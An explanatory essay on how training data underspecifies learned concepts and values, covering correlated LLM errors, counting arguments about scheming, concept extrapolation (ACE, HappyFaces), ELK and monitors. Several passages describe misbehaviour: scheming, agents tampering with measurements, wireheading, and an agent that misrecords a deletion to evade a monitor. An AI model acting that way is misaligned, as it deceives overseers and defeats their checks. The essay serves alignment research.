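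Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend, so whether overall structure converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that measures of neighbours and measures of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

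*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one distribution of inputs and differ on another, so any finding of convergence holds only for the distribution the researchers tested. For underspecified training data, this matters more than the choice of measure. Models that agree about ordinary photos could still diverge on unusual ones, just as the animal and background rules do. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar rules, because two networks could both represent the animal and the background well, and a few labelled examples could still lead one to classify by the animal and the other by the background.

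Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such a gap in 16 language models from eight families, using 800 problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer begins to take shape and 0.274 in the later layers. Some of that drop may come from differences in how models encode their output, but the drop is too large to assume that models with similar early layers process a problem in the same way.

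The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models converged because they had learned the truth, they should be more alike on the problems most got right. Usama and Chang found that pattern in mathematics but hardly any difference in commonsense questions. Their figures are uncorrected, and in a baseline comparison untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high score here is weak evidence of shared concepts. The comparison between hard and easy problems is safer, since the two groups were of similar size and any inflation should affect both.

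### Agreement on wrong answers

The models may instead be similar because they share biases and so make the same mistakes, as the reward models in an ensemble often did.

There is strong evidence that language models share mistakes on multiple-choice tests. On one benchmark with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than that, especially between models with the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one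 model was right on 98.4%, so the models disagreed on most of the questions the vote got wrong.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with shared beliefs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options, but it came mostly from one small model, and only a smaller pattern remained without that model. High agreement on a wrong option is therefore stronger evidence of shared beliefs when the experimenters have varied the order of the options.

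Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, avoided options altogether by asking pairs of models whether single claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

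Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for pairs from the same model family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, so getting a second opinion from another developer's model added very little protection.

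They also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Suppose two models judge "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72" as separate statements. If both models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. A classifier trained to spot shared errors from the models' activations did fairly well on familiar kinds of claims, but much worse on new datasets.

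A different kind of diversity did somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two texts share a lot of structure, a compressed file of both is not much larger than a file of one. With C for compressed size, the distance is

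[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that compress to 1,000 and 900 bytes separately and 1,500 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance they could predict from byte-shuffled copies of the texts, which left differences in the order of the bytes.

Pairs of models with larger remaining distances shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.216, but the correlation was negative on all ten. When groups of five models were chosen for this diversity, the majority answer was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is small partly because current models are so alike, which may be because developers use similar data and methods.

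Both sides of the dispute are right that models resemble each other, but this doesn't show that they share a correct concept, because they also resemble each other where they are wrong. The data also don't show that all large models extend a concept in the same way. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma scored words like "freedom" and "love" differently even after identical preference training, and the OLMo3 checkpoints responded differently to identical fine-tuning. Agreement among several current models is therefore weak evidence that only one rule fits the training data.

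### Counting hypotheses

A related dispute is whether the number of rules that fit the training data can predict an AI system's goals. In a report on scheming (behaving well in training in order to pursue other aims later), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a counting argument. According to this argument, many goals would lead a capable system to behave well in training but only a few are intended, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce an unintended one.

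Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other sum, yet trained networks do generalize to new sums.

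Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rewarded networks for failing in this way. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than guessing on the test. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% test accuracy. Because of inductive bias, the number of functions that fit the training data doesn't determine how likely a network is to learn each one.

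The count also depends on how someone describes the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, illustrates this with a puzzle about a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is a third if its endpoints are chosen at random, a half if its distance from the centre along a radius is chosen at random, and a quarter if its midpoint is. According to the post, counting arguments still provide some evidence, whereas Belrose and Pope reject them entirely.

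The objection is right about probabilities, and the group tables support it, since two rules that fit equally well turned up at rates of 6.5% and 0.5%. But the addition example tests networks on more problems of the same kind, where a wrong rule would lower held-out accuracy, whereas the goals in Carlsmith's argument differ only in situations that training doesn't cover. Wu and Jaburi's networks generalized reliably within the shared entries, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but about nine in ten completed the rest of the table in a way that matched neither known rule.

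## Can rival extensions of a learned value be found before deployment?

A learned standard's extension is the set of verdicts it produces in situations unlike any in its training data. The proposal to look for rival extensions before deployment predates methods such as DivDis, and researchers have since tried it on simple images and on tampered measurements.

### Tanks on sunny days

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* starts from a fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks in a forest. All the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine. A person looking at the photos might have realized that the labels could mean tanks, weather or brightness, and asked which one the developer had in mind. Arbital calls this an ambiguous induction.

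Querying the user about borderline cases can leave the ambiguity undetected. Suppose the network classifies photos by brightness, with a threshold somewhere between 40 and 60 on a scale of 100. To narrow that range, it queries the user about images of middling brightness, which might be nothing but random pixels. The user answers "no tank" every time, so the threshold moves up to 60, which makes the wrong rule more precise. A photo of a tank under clouds would have exposed the mistake, but the brightness rule confidently classifies that photo as "no tank", so the network doesn't query the user about it.

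Arbital suggests ways to find the second concept. One network could generate new examples of the concept it has learned, and another could try to tell them from the real tank photos. If the generated pictures are bright but contain no tanks, that difference points to the missing feature. Alternatively, the developer could block the first concept and train again to see if the network learns a different one. D-BAT later used a similar method to train its second model.

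Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put this problem first among eight research topics. They expected AI systems to learn human values from examples, which would inevitably leave gaps, and they thought existing methods fell short:

- Bayesian classifiers keep track of their uncertainty, but they can notice the ambiguity only if they have a variable for how much the light matters.
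- Active learning, in which a model chooses examples for people to label, usually assumes very simple hypotheses or future inputs from a distribution that the learner can already sample.
- Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one, for example, 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that eventually make no significant mistakes at all.

A system can change its own inputs. For example, an army that hears about a tank detector may start disguising its tanks.

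Any dataset leaves open far more questions than people would want to answer. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about differences in elevation and asks whether people need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. It is obvious to a person that the question about brains matters more, but it may not be obvious to the system.

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that even a moderately capable system could predict what people would say about two rival classifications, so the real problem is motivation. The reply is that such a prediction depends on concepts like "user" and "want", which the system may still be learning. Easier concepts could help the system learn harder ones, but mistakes in the easier ones would carry over.

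Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later recreated the fable in an experiment. They fine-tuned an image model on photos of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the two groups perfectly but did badly on a less biased set of unlabelled photos. Their algorithm then found a second rule, which they illustrated with the two photos on which the old and new rules disagreed most, one in each direction. These photos made it clear that one rule depended on the light and the other on the tank. The evidence consists of sample images, so it shows how to present an ambiguity to people but gives little indication of how reliably the algorithm finds one.

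### Concepts that come apart

The tank photos were ambiguous from the start, but a concept can also become ambiguous later, when the world changes or people learn to describe it in more detail. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind ACE, calls this model splintering.

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, which could stop occurring together. Death is one example. People could once define it as the heart stopping, because anyone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and they would have to change the definition again if someone found a way to repair dead brains. Concept extrapolation, the goal behind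 ACE, would keep as much of the old meaning as possible when the features separate.

Armstrong also gives a formal version. Suppose a factory robot gets one point for every red object, and the factory handles only red cubes and blue eggs. Call this reward R. A reward stated in terms of more features is a "refactoring" of R if it gives the same score in every situation R was designed for. Counting red objects is a refactoring, and so is counting cubes. They start to differ when a red egg arrives. R has splintered if

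R₁(s) ≠ R₂(s)

for two natural refactorings R₁ and R₂ and some situation s that can occur. It has also splintered if no natural refactoring exists.

The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". "Count every red object except the one that arrives next Tuesday" also matches R in all the old situations. If it counted as natural, almost any new object would splinter the reward. Armstrong requires refactorings to be simple, but doesn't settle how to measure simplicity. Diversification methods have the same problem with flexible networks.

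Some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives energy as a concept that had a single clear successor after relativity. The old idea of temperature has two, the quantity in physics and the feeling of hot or cold. Armstrong's moral example is extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which its writers did not intend but which now looks like a natural extension.

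The possible successors also depend on the new data. Armstrong describes pictures of two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", and pictures of two ones labelled "one". Every curve in each digit predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features, although people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. Those two become the useful features if the unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, but other features become useful if the pictures join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one.

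### HappyFaces

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a benchmark called HappyFaces to measure how well an algorithm can find two such features. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every face that isn't smiling has "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word. From these images, the algorithm has to produce one classifier for facial expressions and another for words. Aligned AI wanted both because the labels could have come from someone building an emotion detector or someone building a text reader.

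The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on equal numbers of all four combinations. An algorithm can score 75% without separating the features. If both classifiers use the word, one gets 100% and the other gets 50%, because the word doesn't match the expression in half the images.

The benchmark rewards algorithms that need few conflicting images. It measures the lowest disagreement rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and average performance across rates from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% at a rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% across the range. Low rates matter because a new kind of situation is usually rare at first. Aligned AI eventually wants a method that can recognize an ambiguity from a single image.

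An algorithm could solve HappyFaces by sorting the unlabelled images into four groups, matching two of them to the labelled images, and labelling the other two in both possible ways. That would produce both classifiers without any understanding of happiness. A good score therefore shows that an algorithm can separate features that form clear groups. Separating the features of a concept like harm may be much harder.

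In the interview, Armstrong also describes the faces as a toy version of wireheading, in which an AI system manipulates its own reward signal. If a system earns rewards for images labelled "happy" and later becomes able to change the text, it can write "HAPPY" on a picture of a sad person. A system that had only learned to read the word would count this as a success.

### Tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a problem closer to this. A model predicts several measurements of what an AI agent has done. On trusted data the measurements are always accurate, but on other, harder data the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. "The outcome was good" and "all the measurements look good" are true in the same cases on the trusted data, and the task is to tell them apart on the rest.

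The researchers used two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives, in which the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. ACE and DivDis treated all the untrusted cases as unlabelled.

The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method was a probe for signs of tampering, which scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault but trailed it by more on Generated Stories. DivDis did worse than ACE on both datasets, especially on Generated Stories. ACE and DivDis both beat two simple baselines, one trained only on the trusted data and the other based on the model's own prediction that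 all the measurements would look good.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on cases in which the agent had tampered with some measurements but not others. If an agent were skilled enough to avoid such partial tampering, the probe would lack this training data, which ACE doesn't need.

ACE also relied on prior knowledge of the task. The researchers assumed a minimum disagreement rate of 10%, about the true share of fake positives. They knew that the agent never tampered when the outcome was good, so ACE searched only for cases where the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. This settled which of the two heads to trust, since the correct answer is "bad" wherever they differ. Few questions about values have this structure. If two heads disagreed about whether an assistant should flatter a nervous user, either could be wrong.

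### Copies of a person

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on thousands of human judgements about which actions harm a person. Everyone in the labelled cases is an ordinary biological human who has a living body, acts like a person, and remembers their past. The developer then adds unlabelled descriptions of situations with digital copies of people and trains three heads to disagree about them.

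The first head learns that harm means damage to a living human body, the second that it means stopping something that acts like a person, and the third that it means ending a set of memories that nobody else carries on. All three agree on every labelled case.

| Action | Body | Behaviour | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only running copy of a woman who has died | no harm | harm | harm |
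| Deleting one of two identical copies a second after they separate | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Erasing the only copy of a man, which has been in storage for ten years | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Shutting down a chatbot that imitates a dead man from his letters | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Turning off life support for a body with no brain activity | harm | no harm | no harm |

The developer asks people about the first action. If they answer "harm", that rules out the body head, and asking about the stored copy then decides between the other two heads. Together, the two answers identify a single extension, which thousands of labels had not done.

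The answers could also rule out all three heads, if people think that erasing the stored copy and shutting down the chatbot are both harmful. The developer would then know that none of the heads had learned the intended rule, which is useful, but would still have to find that rule.

### Situations nobody thought of

The heads can disagree about digital copies only if copies appear in the unlabelled data. A nineteenth-century doctor collecting unusual deaths would not have included a heart transplant patient. Many of the most important new situations may be equally hard to foresee, and a system may help create some of them.

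However, the developer only needs to describe a situation, which is much easier than knowing the right verdict. Written descriptions are also easier to collect than photos of unusual scenes. Philosophers have long used thought experiments to test moral intuitions on cases that have never occurred, and a developer could use the same cases as unlabelled inputs. The developer can also add new situations as they arise, and Franklin and colleagues recommend retraining and testing systems regularly during deployment. That would catch some ambiguities only after deployment, but perhaps before they did much damage.

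The network also has to represent the relevant features in a form the heads can use. If it has no such representation of continuous memory, no head can learn the memory rule. This is less worrying for a large language model trained on a lot of text about memory and personal identity than for a small image classifier, though the heads may still be unable to use what the language model represents. Trying several base models, as Benoit and colleagues recommend, may help.

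### Asking a language model for alternatives

Even if the network represents the right features, training may not produce the intended rule. It may help to ask a language model to list in words the rules that fit the labelled cases, then write situations where those rules give different answers. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how complete such lists are when models write them.

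Chen and colleagues used puzzles for which a program could list every correct answer. In one, the model is told which parts of a system change when someone disturbs one part, and has to propose all the causal graphs that fit. In another, it is given the top view of a stack of blocks and proposes the structures that could be underneath. In a third, it proposes logical rules relating the traits of two parents to those of their offspring. They measured validity, the share of proposals that fit the evidence, and recovery, the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model proposed.

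GPT-5 recovered 99.2% of the causal graphs on smaller puzzles. The next table shows recovery on harder ones.

| Model | 160 possible causal graphs | 125 possible block structures | Hardest inheritance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% | 36.5% |

On the causal graphs and block structures, every proposal from these models was valid, but the models missed between a fifth and two fifths of the possibilities. Checking the proposals one by one would not have revealed these omissions. On the inheritance rules, validity also fell, to 65.1% for GPT-5.

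Asking for more proposals may not help much. If a model has probability p of proposing a given hypothesis each time, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a particular rule, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 attempts. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts on the hardest inheritance puzzles, recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 and fell by 9.9 for Gemini. Making the outputs more random didn't reliably help either.

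The models tended to propose simple hypotheses, just as networks tend to rely on simple features. In one test, none of the seven models found any of the more complex inheritance rules. Chen and colleagues then asked for rules of each level of complexity separately. Grok 4 found 17.2% of the complex ones and three other models found a few, but GPT-5's overall recovery fell by 7.7 points because it made fewer attempts at simple rules.

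In a case based on real yeast genetics, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found all the possible hypotheses, while three of the seven models found none. Newer models may well do better on all these tasks. But nobody has a complete list of the possible rules for a concept like harm, so a developer couldn't measure how many a model had missed. A partial list could still be valuable, because even a model that misses a third of the rules might suggest one the developer had never considered. The developer could then check whether any of the heads had learned it.

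### The smallest change that separates two rules

Once a developer has some candidate rules, the next problem is choosing good questions. The method that Khanzadeh and colleagues developed starts from an observed case and looks for the smallest change on which two candidates give different answers. It works as follows:

1. Collect all the candidate causal models that fit the observations.
2. Give each possible change, or intervention, a cost that depends on how far it departs from the observed case.
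3. Find the cheapest intervention for which two candidates predict different results.
4. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that got it wrong.
5. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining candidate now matches it on all permitted interventions up to that cost. The developer doesn't have to know which one is true.

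For the digital copies, the observed case could be the killing of an ordinary person. The smallest change that isolates the body rule is to replace the person's body with a computer and leave behaviour and memory intact. If people still answer "harm", the next question could describe a biological person who has lost all their memories, which separates behaviour from memory. Telling three candidate rules apart takes at least two yes-or-no answers in the worst case, so no other set of questions could guarantee a result sooner. People may also find these cases easier to judge than a story in which everything is unfamiliar.

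Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 18 networks given images of three coloured digits. Some had learned to use the digits' shape, others their colour, and others a mixture. For each image, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits, with a total cost of 4.0, to establish how the network would respond to every permitted edit up to a set cost. Choosing at random among edits that separated the candidates raised the total cost to 5.3, and choosing edits completely at random raised it to 33.9. In 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates, every final guarantee was correct.

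The guarantee can fail without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. Three of the networks had a hidden route that bypassed a component every candidate relied on. When the method could also manipulate that component, 97% of its runs on these networks at the highest cost limit ended with a false guarantee. The method only tests changes on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about the component. Similarly, if the body, behaviour and memory rules all imply that an unfulfilled threat harms nobody, the method would never include a question about such threats, however strongly people disagreed about them.

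Random checks are a partial remedy. Twenty of them exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If the surviving rules are wrong about a share ρ of situations, the number of random questions needed to find an error with probability 1 − β is about

ln(1/β) / ρ

A 95% chance of finding an error takes about 60 questions if the error rate is 5%, and about 30,000 if the mistake affects one situation in 10,000. The networks were also unusually easy to study because each one summarized each digit in a single unit, while ordinary networks spread such information over many units.

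### When people disagree

People may not have a settled opinion about the questions. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't stated from preferences that are still undefined. Asking more questions can reveal only the first kind. People may not yet have a preference about deleting one of two copies a second after they separate. If 55 out of 100 people call it harmful, treating the majority answer as the intended rule would give a false impression of certainty.

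A developer who knows that people disagree about how a value applies in new situations is still better off than one who unknowingly leaves the answer to training. The developer could keep the system out of those situations, for example by forbidding it to copy anyone until people have decided how to treat copies.

Another option is to act cautiously when the candidate rules differ, for example by avoiding any action that at least one head classifies as harmful. This might be reasonable with three heads, but more heads can rule out many more harmless actions. If ten heads each flag an independent random 10% of harmless actions, together they rule out about 65% of them. This approach also fails when all the heads make the same mistake, as happened with the reward models that all favoured lists.

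### Two ways to answer a question

A harder problem arises when people confidently give the wrong answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imagined model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Planners use it to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the model may contain information about the tampering even though the pictures look fine.

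One approach is to train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions using the first model's internal state. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault. People can label the training cases where they are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter fit those labels. A direct translator reports what the first model predicts has happened, and a human simulator reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

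| Camera shows | What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond in place | A thief took it and faked the picture | "No" | "Yes" |

This looks like another case of two rules that agree on the labelled examples. In the cow example, one label on a disputed photo was enough to find the right rule, but here a person's label would select the wrong one, because someone who sees the fake picture will answer "yes". That label eliminates the direct translator and keeps the human simulator.

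The same thing could happen with values. "This response is good for the user" and "a rater would approve of this response" may fit all the comparisons equally well, and asking a rater to choose between them only produces another judgment of what the rater approves of. The news summaries that left out numbers may be a mild example.

In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* cover 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Several used more than one reporter:

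- One idea was to train reporters on different data or with different seeds and keep those that agree. This helps only if some of them are direct translators. If training favours human simulators, they will be in the majority and agree with each other.
- Another was to show each reporter a random part of the first model's internal state, in the hope that some would have enough information to translate but not to simulate. If simulation needs much less information, nearly every part that is sufficient for translation will also be sufficient for simulation.
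- A third was to train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful models, starting with one simple enough that direct translation is easy. But a more powerful model may develop a completely new way of making predictions, and adding a human simulator for it could be easier than learning to translate it.

Diversification, the opposite of the first idea, would train the reporters to disagree. The centre thought that getting even one direct translator into the group would achieve most of the benefit, which is a possible reason to prefer it. But a counterexample to a related proposal shows how it could fail. That proposal rewarded reporters for giving different answers when the camera pictures were the same but the underlying events differed. A reporter could get this reward by using the first model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the picture.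 Likewise, a second reporter trained to contradict a human simulator could give random answers about the diamond and still fit all the labels.

The best reply is that these counterexamples describe what could happen, and most assume that simulating a person is simpler than translating. Armstrong is more optimistic in the AXRP interview. For an AI trained on videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" will always fit the data best, but he expects "people who are actually happy" to be one of the next simplest explanations, far simpler than anything involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, a method that looks for a second rule has a good chance of finding the right one. He calls this a strong belief but says it is unproven.

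In tests with tampered measurements, ACE separated real outcomes from fake ones without labelled examples of tampering, which supports the optimistic view. However, the models were small, and the researchers knew in advance how the two rules would differ. A larger model might have many ways to disagree about the diamond, most of them useless.

Developers could also stage thefts themselves, so that they know the diamond is gone whatever the camera shows, and use those cases to choose between reporters. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal based on simulations and doubted that a reporter honest in simulations would necessarily be honest in the real world. Staging a case for values would be even harder, because the developer would need to know independently that something raters approve of is bad.

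### From a verdict to a deployed system

Choosing the right extension helps only if that extension controls what the deployed system does. In DivDis, the developer deploys the chosen head directly, but a reward model is used to train another model, which may learn a different rule. In the video game CoinRun, agents were rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Franklin and colleagues report that when experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right, because they had learned a different rule that fitted the same reward.

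Aligned AI says it has applied ACE to this game. Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts* reports that the algorithm detects when the coin moves, without any new information about rewards. This is a company's claim in the trade press, which is much weaker evidence than the published tests on classifiers.

A more direct remedy is to put the disputed cases into the agent's training. If people decide that deleting a digital copy is harmful, the developer can train the agent in some situations where a copy is at risk and test it in others. The added cases break the correlation between having a body and being a person, so an ordinary held-out test could reveal an agent that cares only about bodies. The developer would have to repeat the test after any further training, since some of Wu and Jaburi's networks partly lost a rule they had learned.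 The developer would also have to test any new base model, because Wen and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning had different effects at different points in pretraining.

The chosen head could also work as a monitor that checks the agent's actions and blocks harmful ones. Daniels and colleagues suggest monitoring untrusted models as a future use for ACE. A monitor can work even if the agent hasn't learned the right value, but it must correctly identify what the agent did. If the agent deletes a copy and records it as routine file maintenance, a monitor that reads only the record won't detect the harm.
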